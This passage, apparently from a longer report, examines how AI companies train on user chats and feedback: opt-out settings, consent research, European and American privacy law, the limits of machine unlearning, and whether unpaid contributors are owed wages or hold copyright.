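| OpenAI, ChatGPT (November 2026) | Yes, by default, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls | Saved chats stay until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude (July and August 2026) | If the user allows it; new users choose at sign-up | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" in the privacy settings | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
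| Google, Gemini (26 October 2026) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read the chat; 72 hours if the setting is off | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, and keeps what it reviews for up to 3 years |
| Meta, Meta AI (November 2026) | Yes | Objection form in the EU and UK; nothing equivalent in the US | No period stated | No separate rule stated |

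The rules on feedback are the easiest to miss. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Feedback to Google can include other conversations too. Someone who asks Gemini about a medical result in the morning and reports a bad recipe that evening may send Google both chats, along with any files in them.

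Developers have a reasonable case for collecting some context, because a thumbs-down is useless to them if they can't see what the user disliked. Users also press the button deliberately, but they do so to say that an answer was bad, and few would guess that it overrides a privacy setting. The companies could let users send only the answer they are rating.

Users are also less free to refuse at some companies than at others, because they lose more features if they do. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their chat history. At Google, one switch controls both, so people who turn it off lose saved history for new chats, the connection to Google Workspace and the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in a remote browser.

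Turning off training doesn't prevent every use of a person's chats. OpenAI may still train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which give people access to models for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. Anthropic may train its misuse-detection models on conversations that its safety systems flag. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data and using that data to improve its services.

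Organisations get better terms than individuals. OpenAI trains on individuals' content by default, but doesn't train on content from its business, enterprise or education customers unless they opt in.

Meta offers the least choice, at least in the United States. Its statement about training data lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source. Briceño (2025), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that American users had no way to opt out. Meta may still use people's old public posts after they delete their accounts.

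In Europe, people can object through a form. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, followed the steps in October 2026: open the privacy centre, submit a privacy rights request, select Instagram, ask how to object, and choose the option about Meta AI. The form then asks for a reason. Two Instagram users who posted instructions said Meta had approved their objections. Cole, whose account is American, made a computer appear to be in London and saw the option but then got an error message.

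Even a successful objection covers only the objector's own actions. Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless somebody in the chat shares them with its AI, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). The company added in March 2026 that it may train on messages shared this way, so one member of a group chat can make the others' messages available for training.

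WhatsApp users have had another option since May 2026, when Meta began releasing a mode called Incognito Chat. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports Meta's promise that it doesn't save these chats and that nobody, including the company, can see them. This should leave Meta nothing from these chats to train on, although Android Authority noted that Meta didn't state this explicitly in its announcement.

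### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

According to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025), Anthropic didn't train on consumers' chats until 2025. In August of that year, it asked all users of its consumer plans to decide whether to allow this, with an initial deadline of 28 September. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a later deadline of 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users who agreed let the company keep their chats for five years, while the existing 30-day period still applied to those who refused.

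Changing the terms this way was more open than quietly editing a policy, because existing users saw the question on their screens. They could refuse and keep the service. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that a user resumed, so chats left untouched did not become training data.

The design of the question was less fair, because the pop-up had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print, a switch for training that was already on. Field (2025), in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, reported that training would begin immediately for people who clicked "Accept". Someone who clicked it to get back to work could have allowed training without noticing the switch. The five-year period was an improvement in one respect, since Anthropic had kept data associated with feedback for ten years under its July 2024 rules.

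King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared six American developers' policies that year in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. The six were Amazon, Microsoft and the four companies in the table. The researchers assessed each policy mainly against the categories in California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats too.

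The word "appeared" is needed because the researchers studied companies' written policies rather than their practices, and those policies often left out essential information. Google's current notice, for example, explains what happens when "Keep activity" is on but never states outright that the setting is on by default, so a user could read the whole notice and still be unsure.

### Whether people read terms or notice their choices

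Hardly anyone reads licence agreements in full. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those closed it too soon to have read much.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A quick sign-up option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, enough time to read about 300 of its roughly 8,000 words. The terms of service included a clause under which users would give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed it or another clause about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

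Students joining an unfamiliar website for a study may be more careless than someone about to discuss an illness with a chatbot, but real shoppers with money at stake behaved similarly.

If people don't read terms, the layout of the screen strongly influences what they agree to. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested this in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) with cookie notices, the banners that ask permission to track visitors. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, although each saw several designs.

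For a larger test in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans a dubious data-protection plan and varied how hard it was to decline.

| Design of the offer | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 11% |
| Mild pressure, such as a button labelled "recommended" | 26% |
| Aggressive pressure, such as forced waiting and repeated screens | 42% |

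The offer itself stayed the same, so most of the people who accepted under aggressive pressure would presumably have declined a neutral offer.

Default settings also affect how many people agree. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by outside companies if every box started unticked. Many visitors ignore such notices altogether, so this doesn't mean that the other 99.9% object. For the same reason, a chatbot company can't treat a low opt-out rate as evidence that its users approve. These experiments didn't involve decisions about AI training, but chatbots' training settings use the same kinds of buttons and switches.

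Surveying people directly avoids this problem. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. It asked both groups whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without explicit consent from the copyright holders.

| Group | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners | 64% | 31% |
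| General public | 90% | 4% |

Most people in both groups objected, but practitioners were nearly eight times as likely to be in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners find it a burden to trace every rights holder, and that some have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data may help their careers.

The survey isn't representative, because Loakman and Lin recruited respondents in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe. The question also concerned copyrighted works, which people may feel more strongly about than a thumbs-up rating. Still, the survey suggests that the views of people who build these systems are a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

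### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK has its own version. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. That includes a thumbs-down attached to an account and a conversation, but probably not a total of 40 upvotes on Stack Exchange, because nobody can tell from the total who voted. European law therefore protects chatbot users much better than it protects voters on community sites.

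The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent is one of them, though press reports often state that it is always required. If a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Consent must be freely given, so a company generally shouldn't make training a condition of a service that works without it. It must be specific, so agreeing to use a chatbot doesn't cover training unless the company asks about training separately. It must be informed, so the person has to know at least who will use the data and what for. It must also be unambiguous, which requires some positive action. The EU's highest court ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A switch that is on by default has the same weakness. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

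Companies that train on chats mostly rely on a different legal ground, legitimate interests, which doesn't require anyone's agreement. To use it, a company must pass a three-step test. First, it must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as improving its chatbot. Second, using the data must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. Third, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

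A company that wants to train on ratings can easily pass the first step, because improving answers counts as an interest. At the second step, it is less clear whether the company needs the whole conversation or only the answer and the rating. At the third, a chat about depression weighs more heavily against the company than one about recipes. Data about health, religion, sexuality and some other subjects also has extra protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent or another special exception to use it.

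In Gemini, Google relies on legitimate interests to train on typed chats, so European users have to opt out to stop it. It relies on consent to improve its services with audio recordings, and leaves that setting off until the user turns it on. A typed message can be just as private as a spoken one, so the difference is hard to justify from the user's side.

A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask for consent, but it must let people object. Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* says the company offers an objection form because it relies on this ground. Under the GDPR, people object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override theirs. This is why Meta's form asks for a reason, although the company says it will honour every objection.

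In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which applied these rules to AI. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta and many other American technology companies, had asked for the opinion.

Under the opinion, legitimate interests can justify training, but only if it passes the three-step test in each case. The outcome depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, where the data came from and whether it was public. Including the required information in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that people expected the use. Companies can strengthen their case by waiting between collecting data and training on it, and by letting people refuse without giving a reason.

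It also says that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A company has to show that there is only an insignificant chance of anyone using the model to identify people in the training data or extract their data by querying it. Regulators can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase the dataset or even the model.

Meta wrote that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates the opinion, which sets out general tests and doesn't rule on any particular company.

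The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from starting to train AI on adults' public posts on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that would intrude less. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had told users about the plan, and that users could object or make their posts private.

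The association had also argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram in breach of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms. The court disagreed, because putting posts from both services into one training set doesn't link them to the same user.

The decision came in urgent proceedings, where courts make only a preliminary assessment, and it concerned public posts. A user who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage has much stronger grounds to expect privacy, so the ruling gives companies limited support for training on conversations.

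In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm in the law that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, subject to the balancing test and unless another law requires consent. It would also make it easier to keep sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident, as long as the developer tries to avoid and remove it.

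On the first point, the proposed amendments mostly repeat what the regulators' opinion already allows, though critics see them as a gift to AI companies. Contributors would also gain an unconditional right to object to AI training, without having to give a reason. The amendments take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

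### What American law requires

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Briceño quotes the Berkeley lecturer David Evan Harris as saying that Americans have no standardised right to opt out of AI training. Some states give people more rights. Californians, for example, can ask many companies to delete their personal information. In states without such laws, people depend largely on what a company chooses to offer.

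Companies have to keep the promises they make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Under this approach, a company that had promised not to train on chats couldn't safely rewrite the promise and then train on earlier chats. But a company could promise very little from the start, and the warning doesn't itself create a new rule.

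Companies may meet resistance even when they announce changes in advance. In October 2026, Meta published new terms for business accounts that would have let it use content from websites linked to those accounts to train its products. After a backlash, it postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November and deleted the word "train". It then delayed the terms indefinitely, according to Tameez (2026) in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*.

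The journalism site Nieman Lab had found the change and asked lawyers what it meant. A few expert readers can thus protect many people who never open the terms, if the change angers enough of them. Even here the protection was incomplete, because the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

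### What happens to a withdrawal request

A user who discussed depression with a chatbot and gave one answer a thumbs-down might ask a year later to withdraw the chat and the rating. By then, both may be stored as raw data on the company's servers and included in a published dataset, and they may have influenced a reward model and a finished chatbot.

Deletion works best for raw data, since the company can find the chat and erase it. Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days. But privacy measures can prevent deletion. Google disconnects a Gemini chat from the user's account before human reviewers read it, and keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it. This makes it harder for an employee to learn who wrote about depression, for example,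 but it may also make it impossible to find that person's record if they ask for its removal.

When a user opts out of training, OpenAI promises only that it won't train its models on new conversations. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to leave previously stored chats out of future training as well. A ChatGPT user who doesn't want old chats used for training is therefore safer deleting them than relying on the opt-out.

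A project can remove a conversation from the next version of a published dataset, as ShareLM and PRISM offer to do, but it can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. The GDPR requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others using it about a request for erasure. This helps only if the organisation knows who downloaded the data.

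A reward model does not store each vote separately, so the only certain way to remove a vote's influence is to retrain the model without that vote.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described a way to do this with less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts were split into ten equal parts, removing one person's vote would require retraining on only 3,300 of them.

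The method reduces retraining less as withdrawal requests accumulate. Removing ten votes scattered at random would affect six or seven of the ten parts on average (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5). Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, so its predictions are usually worse. The method has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be used for a reward model that a developer has already trained in the ordinary way.

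Once the chatbot is trained, a contributor's vote has influenced its parameters through the reward model, and deleting the reward model wouldn't change them. Anthropic acknowledges that a user's data stays in models that have already been trained, and in training that has already started, even after the user withdraws. Retraining from scratch without that person's data would remove its influence completely, but no company will repeat weeks of expensive training for each request.

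Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust a finished model. A common one reverses ordinary training for the unwanted examples while protecting performance on the rest, by minimising

loss on the data to keep − λ × loss on the data to forget,

where λ sets how hard the method pushes the model to forget. If λ is too small, the model remembers; if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything.

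Reversing a single vote removes its influence only approximately. In the earlier example, a vote for answer A pushed the scores with a strength of 0.27, because the reward model gave A a 73% chance of winning. If later votes raised that chance to 90%, the same vote would have a strength of 0.10. A reverse step of the same kind would therefore undo little more than a third of the original push, and it couldn't undo the vote's indirect effects on what the model learned afterwards.

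Tests on text have been discouraging. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors, trained models on questions about them and then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the standard methods they tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never seen the data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reports that after unlearning, models retained on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely erased the change.

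Unlearning methods may have improved since 2024, but even with better ones, neither the company nor the user could easily verify that a model had forgotten a vote. A researcher can test whether a model has forgotten an invented author by asking it about that author. No such question exists for a thumbs-down, because its only trace is a tiny shift in which answers the model prefers, and another user's vote may have caused the same shift.

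One alternative is to limit each person's influence from the beginning. Under differential privacy, a developer caps how much one person's data can change the model and adds random noise during training. In its strictest form, it guarantees that

P(a given model, with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(the same model, without it).

With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, one contributor's data can make any particular outcome at most about 11% more likely, so someone who learns the result can't tell much about whether that person took part. Adding more noise strengthens the protection but usually makes the model less accurate. This works well for contributors who worry about exposure, but it does nothing for those who object to helping the company at all.

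A user who withdraws a thumbs-down can expect the company to delete the original record, if it can still find it, and to leave it out of later models. This helps because companies replace their models often. But the company may build the next model from the old one, or train it on the old one's answers, and so pass on some of the deleted data's influence.

Regulators can force a company to delete more than an individual could. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. Such an order punishes a company and removes its incentive to collect data improperly, but it requires a legal violation, not just a contributor's change of mind.

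### Asking first: FicSim

*FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing how well AI models recognise similarities between long stories. The researchers avoided many of these problems by asking each author before using their work. They took the stories from Archive of Our Own, a website with more than 15 million works of fan fiction, which is fiction based on existing books, films and games.

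Authors on the site label their stories with tags such as "Slow burn" or "Found Family" to help readers find what they like. The researchers sorted these tags into 12 categories, including plot, theme and style, calculated how similar two stories' tags were in each, and used the results as the reference answers for their test. A tag is an author's judgement about a story, so the test repurposed people's judgements, broadly as training on Stack Exchange votes does.

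The archive already allowed academic researchers to collect tags and other descriptive data. Johnson and colleagues asked for permission anyway, because many writers resent how AI developers have treated their work. They cite a survey in which 96% of authors opposed AI training on their work without explicit consent.

The researchers wrote to each author individually through the site to explain the project and how they would protect the author's privacy. Interested authors received a consent form, under a process that an ethics board had approved. Authors could ask questions and withdraw at any time. After consulting members of fan communities, the researchers also promised not to train models on the stories, and they require anyone who wants the dataset to make the same promise.

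That condition makes withdrawal more meaningful, because if nobody trains on a story, removing it from the dataset leaves no influence behind in a model's parameters. Other researchers may still hold copies, but they have at least agreed to rules about using them.

FicSim is a test, though, and tests need far less data than training does. It is practical to write personally to everyone whose stories are in a small collection, but not to everyone who voted on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. A chatbot company doesn't have that excuse with its own users, because it can put a question on their screens, as Anthropic did in 2025. It could also leave the training switch off until they answer.

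## Whether unpaid contributors are owed wages, and what their licences allow

Employment law can require a company to pay adults who agreed to work for nothing. The US Supreme Court has applied the minimum wage to people who testified that they were volunteers and didn't want to be paid. Under copyright law, someone who never agreed to AI training may own nothing that would let them stop it. Whether contributors meaningfully consented therefore doesn't determine whether a company is acting lawfully.

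### When a volunteer is legally an employee

The main US minimum wage law, the Fair Labor Standards Act, defines "employ" as including "to suffer or permit to work". Taken literally, this would cover anyone who does something useful for a business with its knowledge, but the Supreme Court limited it in a 1947 case about trainee railway brakemen. The trainees did some real work during a course of about a week, but they had no agreement to be paid for it and the railways gained no immediate advantage. The Court held that they weren't employees, and said the Act doesn't cover someone who expects no pay and works "solely for his personal purpose or pleasure", even if other people run the activity for profit.

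The leading case on people who call themselves volunteers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985). The foundation was a religious charity that ran petrol stations, hog farms, clothing shops and other businesses. Most of the roughly 300 "associates" in the case had been drug addicts, destitute or criminals before the foundation took them in. They received food, clothing, shelter and other benefits instead of cash. The trial court valued these benefits at a little over $200 a month per associate, while full-time work at the 1977 minimum wage of $2.30 an hour would have paid about $400.

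The government produced no associate who regarded the work as anything but volunteering, and one testified that the thought of compensation was "totally vexing to my soul". The Court still unanimously held that the associates were employees. Its test was "economic reality", meaning how the arrangement worked in practice rather than what people called it. It reasoned that the associates had depended entirely on the foundation, in some cases for years, and must have expected its benefits in return for their work, so the benefits were wages in another form. The witness who objected to the thought of compensation had also said of the benefits that "we went out and we worked for them".

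The Court gave two reasons for not letting sincere volunteers give up their protection. An employer with more bargaining power could pressure people into saying they volunteered. Unpaid work also lets a business undercut its competitors, which pushes down the wages of people who never agreed to the arrangement. The second reason applies even when the volunteers fully consent. If free votes on chatbots' answers replace paid annotators, the annotators lose income.

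Non-profits have more freedom than companies to use volunteers. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14A* (2015), people may volunteer for a non-profit if they do so freely, for public service, and without expecting or receiving compensation. Such volunteers typically work part-time and don't displace employees. They generally can't volunteer in a non-profit's commercial activities, such as a gift shop. JD Supra's *Is your volunteer really an employee* summarises the department's position on companies as a rule that for-profit employers cannot accept volunteers.

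That rule doesn't make an employee of everyone who reviews a restaurant online, because a court must first decide whether the person was working for the company or using its website for their own ends. The 1947 exception covers the second case, and it expressly includes activities that other people run for profit. Courts use a different test for unpaid interns, based on whether the intern or the employer is the primary beneficiary. Several of its seven factors concern education, so it is a poor fit for someone who votes on a website.

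### What happened when online contributors sued

AOL's community leaders had the best case for wages. In the 1990s, these volunteers moderated the internet company's chat rooms, message boards and download libraries. According to *Aol Case*, a page from the Harvard course Technologies and Politics of Control, two former leaders argued that the role amounted to employment. AOL gave leaders three months of training, required them to work at least four hours a week and had them file timecards for their shifts. They also received free or cheaper AOL accounts, a much smaller benefit than the Alamo associates received but similar in kind.

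The leaders sued AOL in 1999 under the Fair Labor Standards Act. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2006, and AOL settled for $15 million in 2010, so no court decided whether the leaders had been employees. The payment suggests that the claim carried some risk for AOL, but later contributors can't rely on the settlement as a precedent.

Bloggers who wrote unpaid for *The Huffington Post*, a news website, sued for unjust enrichment and deceptive business practices rather than wages, as Koeltl (2012) records in *Tasini v. AOL, Inc*. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that fairness requires you to pay for. The bloggers wanted $105 million, a third of what AOL paid for the site in 2011 ($315 million), according to Mass Law Blog's *You Want to Blog for Huffpost* (2012).

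Judge Koeltl dismissed the suit because the site had never promised to pay and the bloggers had accepted the same bargain repeatedly and "with eyes wide open" (quoted in The Unruly of Law, 2012). On appeal, the bloggers argued they had been duped into believing their work would provide a public service and would not end up with a large media company. The appeals court rejected this argument in December 2012 because their complaint hadn't alleged it. In *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot*, Balasubramani (2012) had hoped the case would test the law on unpaid work and was disappointed that it didn't.

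The argument that failed on appeal resembles the complaint of people whose work AI companies have repurposed. The bloggers knew that a business was publishing their articles, while most people who voted on Stack Exchange before 2021 had no idea that anyone would train a chatbot on their votes. But Koeltl's reasoning also relied partly on the bloggers not expecting payment, and the voters didn't expect it either, so a claim for a share of the profits would still be difficult.

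In *Jeung v. Yelp*, a group of Yelp reviewers claimed that they were employees and that the company owed them wages for writing the content on which its business depended. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case in 2015. He observed that the reviewers used "hired" to mean opening an account, which anyone could do, and "fired" to mean having it closed. Yelp set no shifts and required no minimum number of reviews. Although the reviewers showed that their writing was valuable to Yelp, their claim failed because they did not show that the company had employed them to do it.

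The closest precedent for chatbot feedback is *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*, a suit over reCAPTCHA. Websites used reCAPTCHA to keep out automated programs by asking visitors to type two distorted words. The system had the correct answer for the first word. The second came from a scanned book or newspaper, and text-recognition software had failed to read it. If a visitor typed the first word correctly, the system gave some weight to their answer for the second, and it compared several people's answers to determine the word. Google used the answers to digitise text, so people trying to open an email account were also transcribing for Google.

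Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had signed up for Gmail, sued Google in 2015, alleging that it had profited from people's work without telling them. She relied on consumer protection law and unjust enrichment rather than minimum wage law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the suit in 2016. Corley reasoned that a reasonable person wouldn't have turned down a free Gmail account to avoid typing one more word, and that the few seconds it took were not a loss Google had to pay for.

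The decision makes sense as consumer law, where a hidden fact matters if it would have changed what the customer did. But someone might happily type the word and still object to a particular use of it, such as training a military system. Whether they would have given up Gmail to avoid that use depends mostly on how much they wanted an email account, so it doesn't show whether they consented.

None of these cases ended with a ruling that an unpaid online contributor was an employee. The wage claims over AI training in 2025 came from people whom companies were already paying. That May, for example, an annotator sued the data company Surge AI in California, alleging that it had wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors. No unpaid contributor to an AI model appears to have won wages.

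### An OpenAssistant volunteer, an Arena voter and a chatbot user

An American who wrote replies for OpenAssistant would have a weak claim to wages. LAION is a non-profit association, it gave the dataset away, and its volunteers chose their own hours. Points on a leaderboard are hardly wages, and nobody depended on them for food or shelter. The volunteer's best argument is that other organisations pay for this work, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and the Labor Department considers whether volunteers do work that employees would otherwise do. The other facts probably outweigh this. Volunteers would also struggle to argue that companies that later used the data commercially were their employers, because those companies hadn't organised the work.

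Arena looks more exposed to a wage claim at first, because it is a company that sells evaluations built on people's votes. A lawyer for the voters could cite the Alamo decision to argue that free access to expensive models is payment in kind. Arena's supporters help that argument by describing the arrangement as an exchange.

But visitors get the same access whether they vote or not, and most conversations end without a vote, so it would be hard to show that people receive access in return for voting. Arena also sets no hours, and nobody depends on it for a living. A typical visitor who wants help with an email and picks the better draft is acting for a "personal purpose" in the sense of the 1947 case. The claim would be much stronger if Arena worked more like AOL's programme, for example by giving access only to people who cast 50 votes a week and followed its instructions on how to judge.

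Even a successful wage claim might bring in little. If reading two answers and voting takes a minute, the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour comes to about 12 cents a vote. At that rate, the 82 million votes Arena had reported would come to roughly $10 million, compared with its annualised revenue of $100 million. Because the minimum wage is based on time, it doesn't reflect what a judgement is worth to an AI company.

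A chatbot user who taps a heart is even less like an employee, because the tap is optional and the user is there as a customer. Google won the reCAPTCHA case even though people, unlike the chatbot user, had to type the extra word to continue. Not tapping the heart can also supply a training label, but it involves no work.

Programmers who accept or reject code suggestions are an unusual case, because many do it while their employer is paying them. The maker of the coding assistant gets their judgements as a by-product, so if anyone has been shortchanged, it may be the employer. A chatbot user can have a good complaint about secrecy or privacy without having any claim to wages. Data protection law gives ratings attached to an account more protection than employment law does.

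### How Britain and the European Union would approach it

British courts begin by looking for a contract. The National Minimum Wage Act 1998 protects "workers", who must have agreed to do work personally for someone else. In *X v Mid Sussex Citizens Advice Bureau* (2012), the UK Supreme Court decided that a volunteer adviser fell outside the law against disability discrimination in employment, partly because the adviser had no binding contract to work. Arena's terms of use are a contract with its voters, but they don't oblige anyone to vote. British law also exempts volunteers at charities from the minimum wage. Companies have no such exemption, so a company that required regular unpaid work would risk owing the minimum wage.

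In German law, whether someone is an employee depends mainly on whether they work under another's direction and are personally dependent on them. In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a man who did small jobs through an app, such as photographing product displays in shops, was an employee of the company behind it. He had completed 2,978 jobs in 11 months. Nobody had ordered him to accept any of them, but the app awarded points, and people at higher levels could take several jobs at once and so earn more per hour. The court thought this system steered people into working continuously.

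The reasoning in the German case applies less strongly to OpenAssistant, even though OpenAssistant also had levels and leaderboards. The man in that case was earning a substantial part of his living from the work, and the levels controlled how much he could earn. Points that lead only to a place on a leaderboard give an organisation much less power over people.

EU law has since gone further for paid work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that people are employees when the facts show that a digital platform controls and directs them. It covers only platforms that organise paid work, so it protects many paid annotators in Europe but not voters, volunteers or ordinary chatbot users.

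### What a contributor owns

Copyright can let contributors control how their contributions are used, even if they can't show that they worked for anyone. It protects original expression, such as the wording of an answer, but not the opinion behind it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused protection to the listings in a telephone directory because they lacked even minimal creativity. A vote for answer A over answer B may take a lot of thought, but everyone who prefers A records the same vote, so it contains no expression to protect.

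Ratings that involve more judgement come closer to qualifying for copyright. In 1994 a US federal appeals court protected the estimated prices in a used-car guide because its editors had used professional judgement to produce them. The copyright belonged to the guide's publisher and covered a large collection of estimates. A set of a million ratings might qualify for similar reasons, but the owner would probably be whoever selected and arranged them. The EU also gives a separate right to organisations that invest substantially in building a database, so that right also goes to the site rather than its voters.

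| Contribution | Does the contributor own a copyright? |
|---|---|
| A vote, ranking or thumbs-up | Almost certainly not |
| A corrected date or spelling on Wikipedia | Almost certainly not |
| Undoing vandalism on Wikipedia | Not in the act itself, which restores other people's text |
| A short comment on why an answer was bad | Possibly, if the wording is original enough |
| A long prompt, a Stack Overflow answer or a new Wikipedia paragraph | Usually yes |
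| A chatbot's reply to the user | In the US, not without a human author's creative input |

Most training on votes also requires text, which gives the people who wrote the text more power than the people who voted. Alibaba's Stack Exchange pairs, for example, consist of members' answers. The members who wrote them own the copyright, so a developer needs permission to copy the answers unless an exception applies. Voters have no such right to license. A website can still cover votes in its terms, as Arena does, but a developer who downloads vote totals from a public archive may never have agreed to those terms.

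Developers can therefore often use votes lawfully without permission, because no one has a right to refuse. Voters' lack of this right doesn't show that they agreed.

### What Wikipedia's licence asks for

Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write and release it under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, or CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy and change the text, even for profit, if they credit the source, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. If they publish an adapted version, they must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. For example, a publisher could sell a book of revised Wikipedia articles, but would have to credit the editors and let readers copy the revised text. A link to each article is enough to credit its editors.

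These conditions are easy to follow for a book, but a language model that has learned from an article on the Eiffel Tower keeps no separate copy with a credit attached. Its answer about the tower's height may also draw on a thousand other pages. Developers can easily publish a general list of sources, but it may be impossible to trace a particular sentence of output to the articles behind it.

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, encountered this problem when they assembled a training collection of more than 132 million documents with as little legal risk as possible. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation how a developer could comply. The Foundation replied that many companies training language models "may not be compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules" or with their spirit. It also said that the usual solution, a general notice to a developer's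 customers, would be inadequate because the notice had to reach everyone who received the content.

Bommarito and colleagues left Wikipedia out, but other developers who care about licences have included it. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, described the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text for training language models that draws on Wikimedia's projects. Both teams wanted to respect authors' permissions but disagreed about what those permissions covered.

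The largest companies are less cautious in practice. According to *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft paper, Wikipedia supplied 3% of the training data for GPT-3 and 4.5% for Meta's LLaMA. The paper's main criticism is that the licence has no means of enforcement against AI systems. An individual editor can sue over a copied article, but would need a lot of money and patience to prove what a model took from it. The Wikimedia Foundation can't simply change the terms for everyone, because each page combines the work of many people.

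### Whether the licence applies to training at all

A licence's conditions apply only to someone who needs the permission it gives. American law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Under CC BY-SA, users needn't meet the licence's conditions where such an exception applies. If training is fair use, a developer in the US therefore doesn't have to credit Wikipedia's editors or share the model.

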